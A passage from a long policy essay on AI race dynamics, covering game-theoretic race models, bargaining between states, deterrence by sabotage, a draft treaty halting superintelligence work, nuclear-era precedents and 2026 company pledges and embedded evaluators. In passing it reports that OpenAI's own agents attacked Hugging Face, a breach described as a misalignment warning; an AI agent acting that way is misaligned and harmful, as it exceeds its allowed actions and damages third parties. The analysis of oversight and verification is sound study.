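|---|---|
| Below about 1.6 | Both race |
| About 1.6 to 8.9 | Both pause or both race, depending on what they expect |
| Above about 8.9 | Both pause, without needing to trust each other |

If the loser of a safe race kept 30% of the winner's benefit, the boundaries would fall to about 0.8 and 5.9. Reducing the advantage of winning can therefore encourage cooperation as much as convincing states that a disaster would be worse.

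Unequal states behave differently. Suppose one state would win 80% of the time if both made the same choice, and C is 3. The leader then slightly prefers to pause even if the follower races. Pausing cuts its chance of winning from 80% to about 47%, but it also cuts the chance of catastrophe from 15% to about 8%. The follower races because doing so against a pausing leader raises its chance of winning from 20% to about 53%. In this outcome, which Roussel and colleagues call "Subversion", the leader's example is not enough to make the follower pause.

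The argument that C is rising relies on open letters, opinion polls, government summits and new AI safety institutes. These are good evidence that people worry more about losing control of AI than they did in 2022. They are much weaker evidence that C is rising, because C is a ratio that also depends on how much people expect AI to be worth, and those expectations have grown too.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two firms that can change speed at any time and respond to each other. Society's ability to handle AI safely improves at a fixed rate, slower than the firms' top speed. When the leading firm gets ahead of that level, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

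In an example with invented rates, developing at full speed raises a firm's own profits by 40% a year and lowers its rival's by 20%, while safety improves at half the firms' top speed. If both firms race, their profits grow by 20% a year. If both pace themselves by developing only as fast as safety improves, their profits grow by 10%. When the disaster rate while racing is below 10% a year, the extra growth outweighs the risk, and the firms can't sustain pacing. A firm that slows down alone gives up 20 points of growth, so the disaster rate must exceed 20% a year before each firm will slow down regardless of what it expects the other to do. Between 10% and 20%, either racing or pacing can last.

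The size of the profits doesn't move either boundary in this model, because if profits were ten times larger, the disaster would also destroy ten times as much. The firms cooperate when disaster is more likely, when they take a longer view of the future, or when their earnings from racing grow more slowly. They also can't affect how quickly safety improves. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, a 2025 paper on the race to AGI, likewise treats the rate of safety learning as fixed, and lists this among its limitations. Actual companies choose how much to spend on safety, and Gan's results suggest that they would use part of any safety improvement to go faster.

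### "The Manhattan Trap"

The best-known argument that very high stakes produce a stag hunt is about states. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) assumes that the first state to build superintelligence will gain a decisive military advantage. This assumption makes a race seem necessary, but the paper argues that it also makes the race extremely dangerous. Rivals would have reason to attack the project before it was finished. A system that could defeat any army would be catastrophic if its makers lost control of it. Even if they kept control, the few people in charge could use it to overthrow their own government. The paper concludes that each state would hold back if it expected the other to do so.

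They illustrate this with a payoff of 10 for mutual restraint, 2 for racing alone, 1 for mutual racing and 0 for holding back alone. (Their printed table gives these payoffs only if one reads the column player's result first.) If p is the probability that the other state holds back, restraint has an expected payoff of 10p and racing has one of 2p + (1 − p). Restraint is better whenever p is above 1/9 (about 11%), so on these numbers even very imperfect verification would be enough to favour it.

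But the numbers depend on the most disputed assumption, that a state would rather share restraint than win the race alone. Suppose a safe victory is worth 15, mutual restraint 10 and ruin 0. If racing alone carries a probability q of ruin, it is worth 15 × (1 − q), and mutual restraint is better only if q is above one third. If victory were worth 20, q would have to be above one half. Katzke and Futerman assume that states want to survive and have no wish to dominate others. Victory is then worth no more than mutual restraint, and any real chance of ruin makes the game a stag hunt. So their conclusion depends on what states want as well as on how high the stakes are, because a government that wanted supremacy could face the same dangers and still be in a prisoner's dilemma.

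They also claim that the wider the gap between mutual restraint and mutual racing, the less confidence a state needs in its rival. This is true if the gap widens because mutual restraint gets better, but it may not be if mutual racing gets worse. Suppose mutual racing is worth −10 and holding back alone −20, while the other two payoffs stay the same. The gap has grown from 9 to 20, but a state should now hold back only if it is at least 56% confident that its rival will too.

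The more a state would lose by holding back alone, the more confident it must be that its rival will hold back too. That loss would be enormous if the rival gained a decisive military advantage. *The Manhattan Trap* assumes such an advantage, which may support its claim that states face a stag hunt but also makes good verification more important. The paper's argument that verification could be feasible is stronger, because a superintelligence project would need huge data centres that are hard to hide. The paper notes that smaller or distributed training runs would weaken this point.

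### What developers know about each other

Armstrong and colleagues found that more information can make matters worse, although it would be expected to help if a lack of trust is the obstacle. The next table gives their results for two teams with an enmity of 1 and a μ of 1.5.

| What the teams know | How safe the winner is | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0.75 | 25% |
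| Only their own capability | Half its own capability | 50% |
| Both capabilities | Equal to its lead, up to 1 | 52% |

A team that knows only its own capability takes more risks if it is weak, because it needs to cut corners to have a chance. The winner's capability averages 1, so its safety averages 0.5. When both capabilities are public, the danger comes from close races, because the leader can be only as safe as its lead allows. The average lead is also 0.5.

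The last two results are nearly equal here, and their order can change. With an enmity of 0.5 and a μ of 0.5, the chance of disaster is 78% if teams know only their own capability and 67% if they also know each other's. Knowing nothing remains safest, at 50%, but companies can hardly avoid knowing about their own models.

Later work weakens the case for secrecy. In the original model, the team with the higher score always wins, however small its lead. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022), an early draft of a study that appeared in 2024, makes the result partly random. For one set of parameter values, public information is more dangerous than private information only if the race is decisive enough that a score 0.1 higher gives a team roughly a 65% chance of winning. In less decisive races, public information is safer because teams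 that learn they are far apart stop cutting corners, and this outweighs the added danger when teams learn they are close.

Emery and colleagues also drop the assumption that only the winner's AI can cause a disaster. If overall safety depends partly on the loser, each team bears fewer of the consequences of its own carelessness. In the example where no team knows its own or any rival's capabilities, giving the loser's precautions half the weight would cut each team's safety from 0.75 to 0.375 and raise the chance of disaster from 25% to 62.5%. This matters for frontier AI because the second-best model is often nearly as capable as the best.

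Stafford, Trager and Dafoe study a race that unfolds over time in *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022). According to Emery and colleagues' summary, a larger gap between the rivals makes disaster more likely when enmity is high and less likely when it is low. Revealing a large lead might therefore calm friendly competitors but provoke hostile ones.

In the models of Armstrong and Emery, each team chooses its safety level once, so information can affect how hard a team races but can't help anyone enforce an agreement. Transparency is much more useful in Fudenberg and Koh's model, where firms can react to what they see. If firms in that model can hide their newest AI models until deployment, a longer delay lets a cheating firm build a bigger lead before its rival responds.

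With the invented rates from the earlier example, pacing can't last if the disaster rate is below 10% a year, even if firms disclose their progress immediately. At 11%, it lasts only if firms learn of each other's progress within about six months. At 15%, they can wait about three years, and above 20%, pacing can last regardless of the delay. Information is therefore most valuable when the danger is just large enough for cooperation to be possible. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that embedded evaluators, outside assessors with ongoing access to a company, could shorten the delay. Their earlier *Racing to Ruin* (2026) also studies how quickly rivals notice each other's decisions, in a race where a firm that stops can't start again.

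Gan considers a more radical form of openness, in which every company immediately publishes everything it learns about making models more capable. No company could then get ahead, so they would all slow to the coordinated pace. Gan acknowledges that real companies publish late and keep some work private, which would bring back part of the race. Gan also acknowledges that foreign rivals could read the results.

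What a developer discloses and what others can do with the information both matter for policy. Publishing capability scores during a close and hostile race could make it more dangerous if no agreement is in place. Once there is an agreement, developers need much of the same information to detect and respond to cheating.

### Experiments with a shared disaster

All these models assume that players calculate correctly and know which game they are in. Economists and biologists have tested how real people behave when a group must cooperate to avoid a shared loss. They designed the experiments with climate change in mind, but AI developers face a similar basic problem.

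Milinski and colleagues (2008), in *The Collective-Risk Social Dilemma and the Prevention of Simulated Dangerous Climate Change*, put students into 30 groups of six and gave each student €40. In each of ten rounds, a student could pay €0, €2 or €4 into a common account. If the group's payments reached €120, everyone kept the money they hadn't paid in. Otherwise, they all risked losing it. A student who paid an equal share of the target would keep €20.

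| Chance of losing everything if the group fails | Expected payoff from paying nothing in a failing group | Groups that reached the target |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | €4 | 5 of 10 |
| 50% | €20 | 1 of 10 |
| 10% | €36 | 0 of 10 |

Higher expected losses made people cooperate more. But at a 90% risk, half the groups still failed, even though every student would have been far better off in a group where everyone paid an equal share. This version is a stag hunt, since someone who expects the group to fail would waste money by paying. The results suggest that even when stakes are high enough to make cooperation an equilibrium, people may not reach it.

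*Climate Negotiations under Scientific Uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012) tested what happens when people don't know how much cooperation they need. Members of ten-person groups could announce how much they planned to contribute before deciding how much to give. When they knew that 150 units would prevent a disaster, most groups succeeded. When the required amount could be anywhere from 100 to 200 units, groups almost always failed. Uncertainty about how much they would lose in a disaster made little difference.

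The reason is that uncertainty about the threshold turns a stag hunt back into a prisoner's dilemma. When the threshold is known, one person's contribution can be decisive. If it is 150 units and the others have given 149, one more unit prevents the disaster. But if any threshold between 100 and 200 is equally likely, one more unit lowers the chance of disaster by only one percentage point. That reduction is worth 15 cents to someone who would lose €15 in the disaster, so they won't pay €1 for it, even though it would be worth €1.50 to the group of ten.

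Frontier AI looks more like the version with the uncertain threshold. Nobody knows at what capability a loss of control becomes likely, so no company can be sure that its own restraint will decide the outcome. Developers could agree on a limit, such as a maximum size for training runs. Crossing it wouldn't by itself cause a disaster, so the response they expected from the other parties would have to deter them.

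We can't tell from the experiments how likely AI companies are to cooperate. The students were playing for small sums, and companies can hire experts, sign contracts and ask governments for help. But the students had an easier problem in one respect, because nobody in these groups could win a prize by getting ahead of the others.

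## Bargaining between states as the stakes rise

The games between developers allow only one form of cooperation, in which everybody paces. States negotiating over AI could choose among many deals. They could freeze training runs at a size that keeps the leader ahead, or let the follower catch up first. Two governments might prefer every one of these deals to no deal and still go years without signing one, because each is waiting for the other to accept the worse terms.

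### Holding out for better terms

Fearon's *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (1998) models cooperation between states in two stages. First, two states bargain over which of two deals to adopt, and each prefers a different one. Until one gives way, both suffer from having no agreement. Once they have a deal, each is tempted to cheat on it.

Suppose each deal is worth $60 billion a year to the state it favours and $40 billion to the other, and having no agreement costs each state $100 billion a year. Both discount the future by 10% a year. Getting the better deal is then worth an extra $20 billion a year indefinitely, or $200 billion today. Holding out costs $140 billion a year, the difference between the worse deal and none. A state breaks even by holding out if its rival concedes at a rate of 140 ÷ 200 = 0.7 a year. In equilibrium both states concede at this rate. If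 a rival gave in more readily, a state would never concede, and if the rival gave in less readily, it would concede at once. The average wait is 1 ÷ 1.4 years, or about nine months. In general,

average delay = g ÷ [i × (w₁ + w₂)]

Here g is the yearly difference between the better and worse deals, i is the discount rate, and w₁ and w₂ are what each state gains per year from the worse deal compared with no deal.

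In the second stage, a state that cheats profits until its rival notices, and then cooperation ends for good. A state will keep to the deal if its rival would notice cheating within

longest safe lag = (1 ÷ i) × ln[(a + c) ÷ (a − z)]

Here a is the yearly gain from cheating unnoticed, c is the yearly cost of having no agreement, and z is what the deal is worth to that state each year. The next table assumes cheating is worth $1 trillion a year and gives the lag for the state with the worse deal.

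| Discount rate | Average delay before agreement | Longest safe lag in noticing cheating |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4 months | 8 months |
| 10% | 9 months | 16 months |
| 5% | 17 months | 33 months |
| 2% | 3.6 years | 6.8 years |

Many political scientists had argued that states cooperate more easily when they care more about the future. Fearon agrees that this makes agreements easier to enforce. But better terms are worth more to a state that expects to live with them for decades, so patient states also hold out longer. The delays in the table come from the slowest equilibrium in his model. In other equilibria, one state may concede at the start.

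Fearon also notes that standoffs are less likely when the harm from having no agreement is large compared with the value of what the states are arguing about. His formulas can therefore show how rising stakes affect both stages. The next table keeps the discount rate at 10% and multiplies one amount at a time by ten.

| What grows tenfold | Average delay | Longest safe lag |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 9 months | 16 months |
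| Everything | 9 months | 16 months |
| The cost of having no agreement | 5 weeks | 7 years |
| The gap between the better and worse deals | 7 years | 16 months |
| The gain from cheating unnoticed | 9 months | 7 weeks |

As in the race models, raising all the stakes tenfold changes nothing, except that each month of delay does ten times as much harm. Fear of a catastrophe makes having no agreement worse, which helps in both stages. A more valuable technology makes cheating more tempting and, if the terms decide who leads, widens the gap between the deals. An AI agreement could easily decide who leads, since a freeze preserves whatever ranking exists when it starts.

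Real negotiators can compromise, unlike those in the model. Fearon accepts that compromise offers might shorten a standoff, but long delays can still occur when neither state knows how much the other would suffer without a deal. A state can then hold out to prove that it can withstand the wait. The state that would suffer less without a deal usually gets its way, so a government that openly fears AI may weaken its position in the talks.

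States can't always solve this by sharing what they know. Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* gives the example of the 1904 war between Russia and Japan. Russian leaders thought they would almost certainly win, while Japan's chief of staff put his side's chances at 50%. Japan had much better intelligence about both armies, but states rarely reveal such information because an enemy can use it. A government with a powerful unreleased model would have a similar problem. Demonstrating the model might win the government better terms, but it could also help a rival copy or sabotage the model.

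A believable deadline can help states reach agreement. In the Kennedy Round of trade talks, the decisive concessions came in May 1967, just before the American negotiators' authority from Congress ran out. In Fearon's model, states also settle sooner if the benefits of cooperating will last only a short time. Two governments would therefore have less reason to hold out for better terms if both expected AI to become impossible to monitor within a few years.

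### Promises that a future leader could break

Failed bargaining can also end in war. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, a forum post that builds on Fearon's work, starts from the premise that war destroys so much that both sides could do better by dividing what they are fighting over according to their strength. Rational states may fight anyway, the post argues, either because they hide what they know or because they can't make binding promises. It argues that the second reason is more dangerous in the period before a state builds superintelligence.

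Suppose states A and B share something worth $100 trillion, of which $10 trillion comes this year and the rest later. A war would destroy a fifth of the value and give the winner everything left. The two are equally strong today, but B's AI project will raise B's chance of winning to 90% next year.

- If A attacks now, it can expect half of $80 trillion, or $40 trillion.
- If A waits, the most B can give it this year is the whole $10 trillion. Next year B needs to offer only what A could get by fighting then, which is 10% of $72 trillion, or $7.2 trillion. A ends up with about $17 trillion.

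So A attacks. Both would prefer a deal that gave A $45 trillion and B $55 trillion, but B would have no reason to honour it once B was ahead. If B's chance were going to rise only to 55%, A could expect about $42 trillion by waiting and wouldn't attack. A attacks only if B's chance is going to rise above about 58%.

Powell (2006) argues that the same basic mechanism underlies preventive wars, which states start because a rival is growing stronger, and pre-emptive attacks, which they launch because striking first is an advantage. Tingley points out that caring more about the future makes war more likely in this situation. If the later years in the example were worth $190 trillion instead of $90 trillion, A would attack even if B's chance were going to rise only to 55%, because one year's compensation would be too small.

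States normally deter cheating by threatening to retaliate. Fearon warns that this can fail when events now shift the future balance of power, since the cheat may become too strong to punish. An AI lead might have this effect. Chan and colleagues think that a state could use an intelligence explosion to turn a modest military lead into a decisive one, for instance in cyberspace, and that rivals might threaten or attack it first. But they also think the shift could be smaller or slower, because new technologies would still need experiments and supply chains, and rivals might acquire the same capabilities. If developers paced their work, that could also slow the shift and give rivals less reason to attack.

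The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, and it didn't attack the Soviet Union. This is some evidence that a state with a decisive lead may show restraint rather than use it for conquest. But the American lead was less decisive than it sounds, because the United States had only about a dozen bombs in 1947.

### Agreeing before anyone knows who will win

If these problems come from one state pulling ahead, governments might do better to agree before they know which state that will be. Suppose winning the race is worth 100 to a state, and losing or suffering a disaster is worth nothing. Racing has a 15% chance of disaster, and an agreement would let the two states share the 100 safely. If the states are equally likely to win, racing is worth 42.5 to each and an equal share is worth 50, so both should sign.

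Now suppose the two states learn that one of them has a 90% chance of winning. Racing is worth 76.5 to that state and 8.5 to its rival. An agreement would still save 15 in total, but the leader will sign only if it gets more than 76.5. In Fearon's model, a lopsided deal between equally powerful states is harder to enforce, because the state with the smaller share has more reason to cheat. He finds that weaker states will tolerate worse terms, so a rival with very poor prospects might still comply.

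The argument against an early deal is that governments may not yet see enough danger to accept restraint. If both states think the chance of disaster is 1%, an equal deal made before anyone knows who will win is worth only 0.5 more to each than racing. The burden of intrusive inspections could easily outweigh that gain.

The best time to negotiate would therefore be after governments recognise the danger and before they know who will win. That period might be very short, because evidence that AI is dangerous is often also evidence about who has the best AI. The Hugging Face breach, for example, was a warning about misalignment, but it also showed what American models could do.

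Uncertainty about who is ahead can also make states race harder. Emery and colleagues describe how Edward Teller, a physicist on the Manhattan Project, feared that a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere and urged the American government to delay. The government continued, partly because it didn't know how close Germany was to a bomb. Emery and colleagues also cite a claim that the project kept taking unnecessary risks after it was clear Germany would lose the war, so better information wouldn't necessarily have slowed it down.

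### Negotiating from a lead

Some people want the United States and its allies to stay ahead so that they can set the terms. Amodei proposed a version of this in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, in which a coalition of democracies would gain a clear advantage in AI, partly by limiting rivals' access to chips. To win other countries' support, the coalition would then threaten them with its military superiority and offer them a share of AI's benefits.

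American leaders reasoned similarly in the 1950s. In a 1955 memo that Fearon quotes, the secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, argued that the Soviet economy couldn't keep up with American military output indefinitely. He thought this gave the United States its "maximum bargaining power", which it shouldn't give up without getting much in return. Dulles was arguably right about the Soviet economy in the long run, but the arms race went on for more than thirty years and the Soviet Union built an arsenal to match America's.

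At first this strategy needs little verification, because the leader can restrict chip sales and watch its rivals through its own intelligence services. But the leader has to know how large its lead is, and it will need a way to check compliance once it makes a deal. Timing is a bigger problem than verification. If China is only about six months behind, as ChinaTalk estimates, it can expect to catch up during lengthy negotiations, so it has good reason to wait for better terms. If the American lead is about to become decisive, China has a reason to strike first, and an American promise to share the benefits later would be hard to believe. The strategy therefore works best with a lead that lasts for years but doesn't threaten anyone's survival, and nobody knows how to create such a lead deliberately.

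### Threatening to disable a rival's project

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, expect rivals to strike first and argue that this threat could make the situation more stable. A state that tried to dominate through AI could expect its rivals to sabotage the project, at first covertly, then with open cyberattacks, and as a last resort by bombing its data centres. If every state expects this, none should make the attempt. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with mutual assured destruction in nuclear strategy.

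Hendrycks and colleagues reject both obvious alternatives. They argue that a project to gain a monopoly would be too easy to see and attack, and that a voluntary moratorium would fail because states want the dangerous capabilities and couldn't trust one another to stop. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, argue that capable states would probably threaten sabotage in any case. If so, the practical question is how to keep those threats from causing a war.

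MAIM does address the commitment problem. In the earlier example, A attacks because next year will be too late. If A could still disable B's project next year, it could wait. But this works only as long as A's ability to attack keeps up with B's defences, and B's AI might improve those defences a great deal.

States would verify mainly by spying, which doesn't require the other side's consent, with inspections as a supplement. But spies would have to recognise a bid for dominance, which is much harder than recognising a missile launch. An intelligence explosion driven by software could take place in a data centre that looks the same as before. Even OpenAI was slow to notice its own agents' attack on Hugging Face. If 5% of a rival's large projects were real bids for dominance, and spies identified 80% of those but wrongly flagged 10% of the others, about 70% of their alarms would be false.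 Requiring stronger evidence would reduce false alarms, but spies would then miss more real bids.

The rival also has to believe the threat. In July 1914 the Russian foreign minister warned that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. Fearon recounts that German leaders discounted the warning because Russia had a reason to give it whether or not it would fight. A state can make a threat more credible by doing something costly, such as mobilising troops, but this can increase the risk of war.

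Past behaviour gives MAIM only partial support. Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981. But in 1963 the Kennedy administration failed to interest the Soviet Union in joint action against China's nuclear programme, and China tested a bomb the following year. Neither superpower attacked the other's nuclear programme. States have been more willing to sabotage weaker countries than rivals that could retaliate severely, and MAIM depends on threats between the strongest states.

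### A verified international halt

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Under it, the United States and China would lead a coalition that stops progress towards superintelligence until developers can build it safely, which might take decades. Other countries would have to join. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States and China stopped without enforcing the halt elsewhere, the next country would probably catch up within a couple of years.

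The draft limits training runs by the total number of calculations they use.

| Size of training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² operations | No approval or monitoring |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ | Approval and monitoring |
| Above 10²⁴ | Prohibited |

These limits are strict. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, used about four times as much computing power as the draft would allow. People could keep using existing models. Governments would find existing chips through sales records, electricity use, whistleblowers and surprise inspections, and would track new ones from the factory. Any group of chips with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s, which are worth about $500,000 in total, would have to be kept in a monitored facility. Inspectors would have continuing physical access to the chips there until engineers could build tamper-resistant monitoring into them.

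If each H100 performed 10¹⁵ operations a second during training, 16 of them would take about a week to reach the lower threshold and two years to reach the upper one. A lone group with a legal cluster could therefore do little harm in a short time. But 1,600 hidden chips could reach the upper threshold in a week, and they would cost about $50 million, a small sum for a government. Inspectors would therefore have to find secret sites far smaller than a frontier data centre.

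Better algorithms would be a bigger problem. If training efficiency kept doubling every 4.5 months, a training run at the legal limit two years from now would be as effective as one 40 times larger is today. The draft therefore also restricts research, which inspectors would monitor partly through interviews and whistleblowers to enforce the rules. These sources provide much weaker evidence than a count of chips, because researchers can test some ideas on very little hardware.

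Scher and colleagues admit that the treaty would give up useful AI, cost industry a lot, surrender America's lead and risk leaking secrets to inspectors, and that the political will for it doesn't exist. They argue that racing is worse, and that delay will make verification harder as chips spread to more places. Their treaty includes disrupting forbidden projects if necessary, so even the halt relies on a threat like MAIM's. Unlike under MAIM, states would have agreed beforehand on what counts as a violation, which should reduce false alarms and misread threats.

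### What past agreements suggest

Several agreements from the nuclear age onwards allow a rough test of these ideas.

| Case | Were the stakes rising, and did governments see it? | Could states check compliance? | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan, 1946 | Yes, after Hiroshima | Only with inspectors on Soviet territory | No agreement |
| Hotline, 1963 | Yes, after the Cuban missile crisis | Yes, by using it | The two countries kept it and modernised it |
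| Partial test ban, 1963 | Yes, after the crisis and years of fallout | Yes, from a distance | Testing moved underground |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Partly, but many thought the weapons of little military use | No | The Soviet Union cheated on a huge scale |
| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | Yes, after the discovery of the ozone hole | Mostly | Production of the worst chemicals nearly ended |

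Under the Baruch Plan, an international authority would have controlled all dangerous nuclear work and sent in inspectors, and no country could have vetoed the punishment of violators. The United States would have given up its bombs once the controls were working, but the Soviet Union wanted it to destroy them first. Each government was asking the other to give up something it might not get back, which is an example of the commitment problem. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons, and it still couldn't get an agreement. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949. Historians still disagree about whether either side wanted the talks to succeed.

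The hotline between Washington and Moscow was far easier to agree on. Messages between the two governments had taken hours during the Cuban missile crisis, and neither could gain much by cheating on an agreement to speed them up.

The test ban shows how verification shapes what states can agree on. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain voluntarily stopped testing in 1958, but the pause ended in 1961 when the Soviet Union resumed. Meanwhile, the two superpowers spent years negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests, but couldn't agree on how many inspections the Soviet Union would allow. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, didn't trust American inspectors not to spy. According to Fearon, he told an American envoy, "You can't stop the mouse from going for the cheese." Inspectors in AI data centres would arouse the same suspicion.

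The 1963 treaty covered only tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each side could detect without inspectors and respond to by resuming its own tests. The missile crisis may have made the leaders more willing to agree, but the limits of monitoring explain why they settled for a partial ban. The two superpowers carried out more tests after the treaty than before it. Fearon similarly argues that the 1972 limits on missiles became possible once satellites could count the launchers.

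Governments signed the Biological Weapons Convention without any system of inspection. The United States gave up little by signing, because it had already given up its biological weapons in 1969. The Soviet Union then secretly expanded its programme, and in 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. States have rarely used such weapons since, but the treaty may have had little to do with that. Emery and colleagues mention the argument that biological weapons are unattractive because they can easily infect whoever uses them.

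The Montreal Protocol is the most encouraging case. Scientists reported the Antarctic ozone hole in 1985, and two years later governments agreed to halve production of the main chemicals responsible. They later tightened this to a phase-out, restricted trade with countries that stayed out, and paid poorer countries to comply. A few companies made most of the chemicals and were already developing substitutes. Scientists could also detect cheating by measuring the air. In 2018 they reported unexpected emissions of one banned chemical, which other researchers later traced largely to eastern China, and the emissions then fell. In Fearon's formula, the gain from cheating was small compared with the shared loss, since no country could gain a decisive advantage by making more refrigerant than its rivals. AI has no comparable substitute, and the gain from cheating could be enormous.

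Five cases are far too few to separate the effects of rising stakes, awareness and verification. They are also famous, and three are mainly between the same two powers. Fearon points out that states rarely begin serious talks unless they expect to be able to enforce the result, so a list of negotiated treaties makes enforcement look like less of an obstacle than it is. He suggests studying a whole issue over many years, including periods when nobody negotiated seriously. When he did this for American and Soviet arms control in the 1950s and 1960s, he found that monitoring was a real difficulty but agreeing on terms was a bigger one. If AI is similar, better ways of inspecting chips would remove one obstacle, but governments could still spend years arguing over who gets to stay ahead.

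## Testing a coordination proposal against the argument

Someone who accepts the case for coordinating still has to decide whether a particular plan would help. Six questions cover most of the factors that mattered in the models of races and negotiations.

1. Whom does it bind? If a serious competitor stays outside, everyone inside is pacing while a rival races.
2. What does it limit? Inspections and delayed releases may make failures less likely, but capability grows more slowly only if developers limit training or the use of new models in research.
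3. What triggers it? Somebody has to decide when the condition has arrived, and a company judging its own model has a reason to decide that it hasn't.
4. How can outsiders verify it? Rivals will keep pacing only if they would notice cheating in time to respond.
5. What does a breach cost? A promise that costs nothing to break adds little to what the company would have done anyway.
6. Does the incentive to leave grow with the stakes? In the game between companies A and B, racing was better by 3, so a penalty of 4 would have stopped it. If the prize and the losses all grew tenfold, racing would be better by 30 and the same penalty would be useless.

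The table applies these questions to the main plans and agreements of 2026.

| Case | Binds | Limits | Trigger | Verification | Cost of a breach | Does the incentive to leave grow? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's scaling policy after February | Anthropic | Handling of dangerous models, with no pledge to pause | Thresholds that Anthropic judges | Risk reports, some with outside review | Criticism | Yes |
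| Company pauses, summer and autumn | The company that pauses | Its own training or releases | A breach at OpenAI, Anthropic's own judgement | Mostly the company's word | None set | Yes |
| Amodei's plan, September | Anthropic at first, then others | Pace, but only in the later steps | None, since he wants to start now | Embedded evaluators | None until governments act | Yes for pace, less for evaluators |
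| Amodei's principles, November | All American frontier companies, if Congress agrees | Training, internal use and release | Thresholds set by an agency | Official or licensed testers, embedded evaluators | The government blocks the model | Yes, but so does the penalty |
| White House Accord, September | Six companies | Nothing about pace | None | An outside auditor | Criticism | Little |
| US–China steps, September to November | Two governments | Nothing about pace | An incident, for the hotline | Easy for a hotline, hard for military promises | The other side may stop cooperating | Little for the hotline, more for military use |

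### Promises by a single company

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out how the company will handle models as they become more dangerous. Anthropic rewrote it in February 2026 and dropped its pledge to pause. The old pledge did badly on most of the six questions. It bound only Anthropic, so it became harder to keep whenever a rival moved ahead, and Anthropic could withdraw it facing only criticism.

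Another pledge, made in June, was to slow down only if every rival did too. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a commentary by a programmer who uses Anthropic's products, dismisses it as a pledge that "never has to be kept". That is a little unfair, because offering to slow down if everyone else does is a sensible move in an assurance game. But the offer is worth much more if the companies can check on one another, and in June they couldn't.

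The policy still has thresholds, and Anthropic decides when it has crossed them. In May, METR found that the company's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because the argument left out the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR's Ajeya Cotra wrote in November that Anthropic seemed to have already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Cotra's assessment does not oblige Anthropic to act.

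Companies have also slowed down without having promised to. OpenAI paused training after the Hugging Face breach. Anthropic's six-week delay came later. Amodei says no incident caused it and that he will extend it if the security work isn't good enough by January. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that dozens of engineers have moved from improving capability to safety and security, with more than 100 to follow.

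Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic had a three-month lead, it would be giving up half of it. Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside the company saw the original start date or will see the new one. The blog accepts that some delay occurred, since Anthropic had disclosed one of over a month in its October share prospectus, where a false statement would carry legal risk. It also points out that new products kept coming out, including two models on 9 November.

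Anthropic is also holding back the general release of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse. This protects the public from criminals who would use those models, but the company can still use them to help build their successors. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile commentary, relays claims by people familiar with both companies that Anthropic and OpenAI have unreleased models far more capable than anything they sell. Holding back releases may therefore do little to slow capability growth, and it widens the gap between the models companies have and the models outsiders can study.

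### Embedded evaluators in practice

Amodei's September plan has three steps: embedding evaluators in every frontier company, coordinating on pace among companies in democracies, and coordinating with China. Companies have so far tried only the first step. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes Amodei as saying that evaluators can check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether a company follows the practices it claims to follow. Altman promised that OpenAI would give evaluators similar access.

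On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR employees were working inside the company. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, they have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic fears architecture leaks because evaluators may also work for its competitors. Anthropic says it will generally share architectural details when the risk justifies it.

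METR can publish its findings on risks, incidents and company practices without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can require redactions in a few narrow categories, and METR can publicly object to them without revealing what was redacted. Reuters had reported earlier that week that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what reviewers published, so METR seems to have had to bargain for these terms. Other evaluators have weaker terms. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit that is reviewing part of Anthropic's August risk report, needs permission to publish.

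Funding for evaluators is a problem too. The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation work over five years. Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for its work, although it thinks pooled or government money should replace this in the long term. Clubic lists freedom from financial dependence among Anthropic's own requirements for evaluators, which is hard to reconcile with this arrangement. METR uses its own funds and says it takes no money from AI companies or their executives, but critics such as David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, still question its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff.

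Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs makes a more practical objection in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He says six people can't audit a frontier company, and that the large banks Anthropic uses as a comparison get whole teams of resident examiners. The objection is strong if the evaluators are supposed to find every danger. But a pacing agreement would give them narrower jobs, such as confirming that a training run hasn't started, and six people with access to the right records could probably do that.

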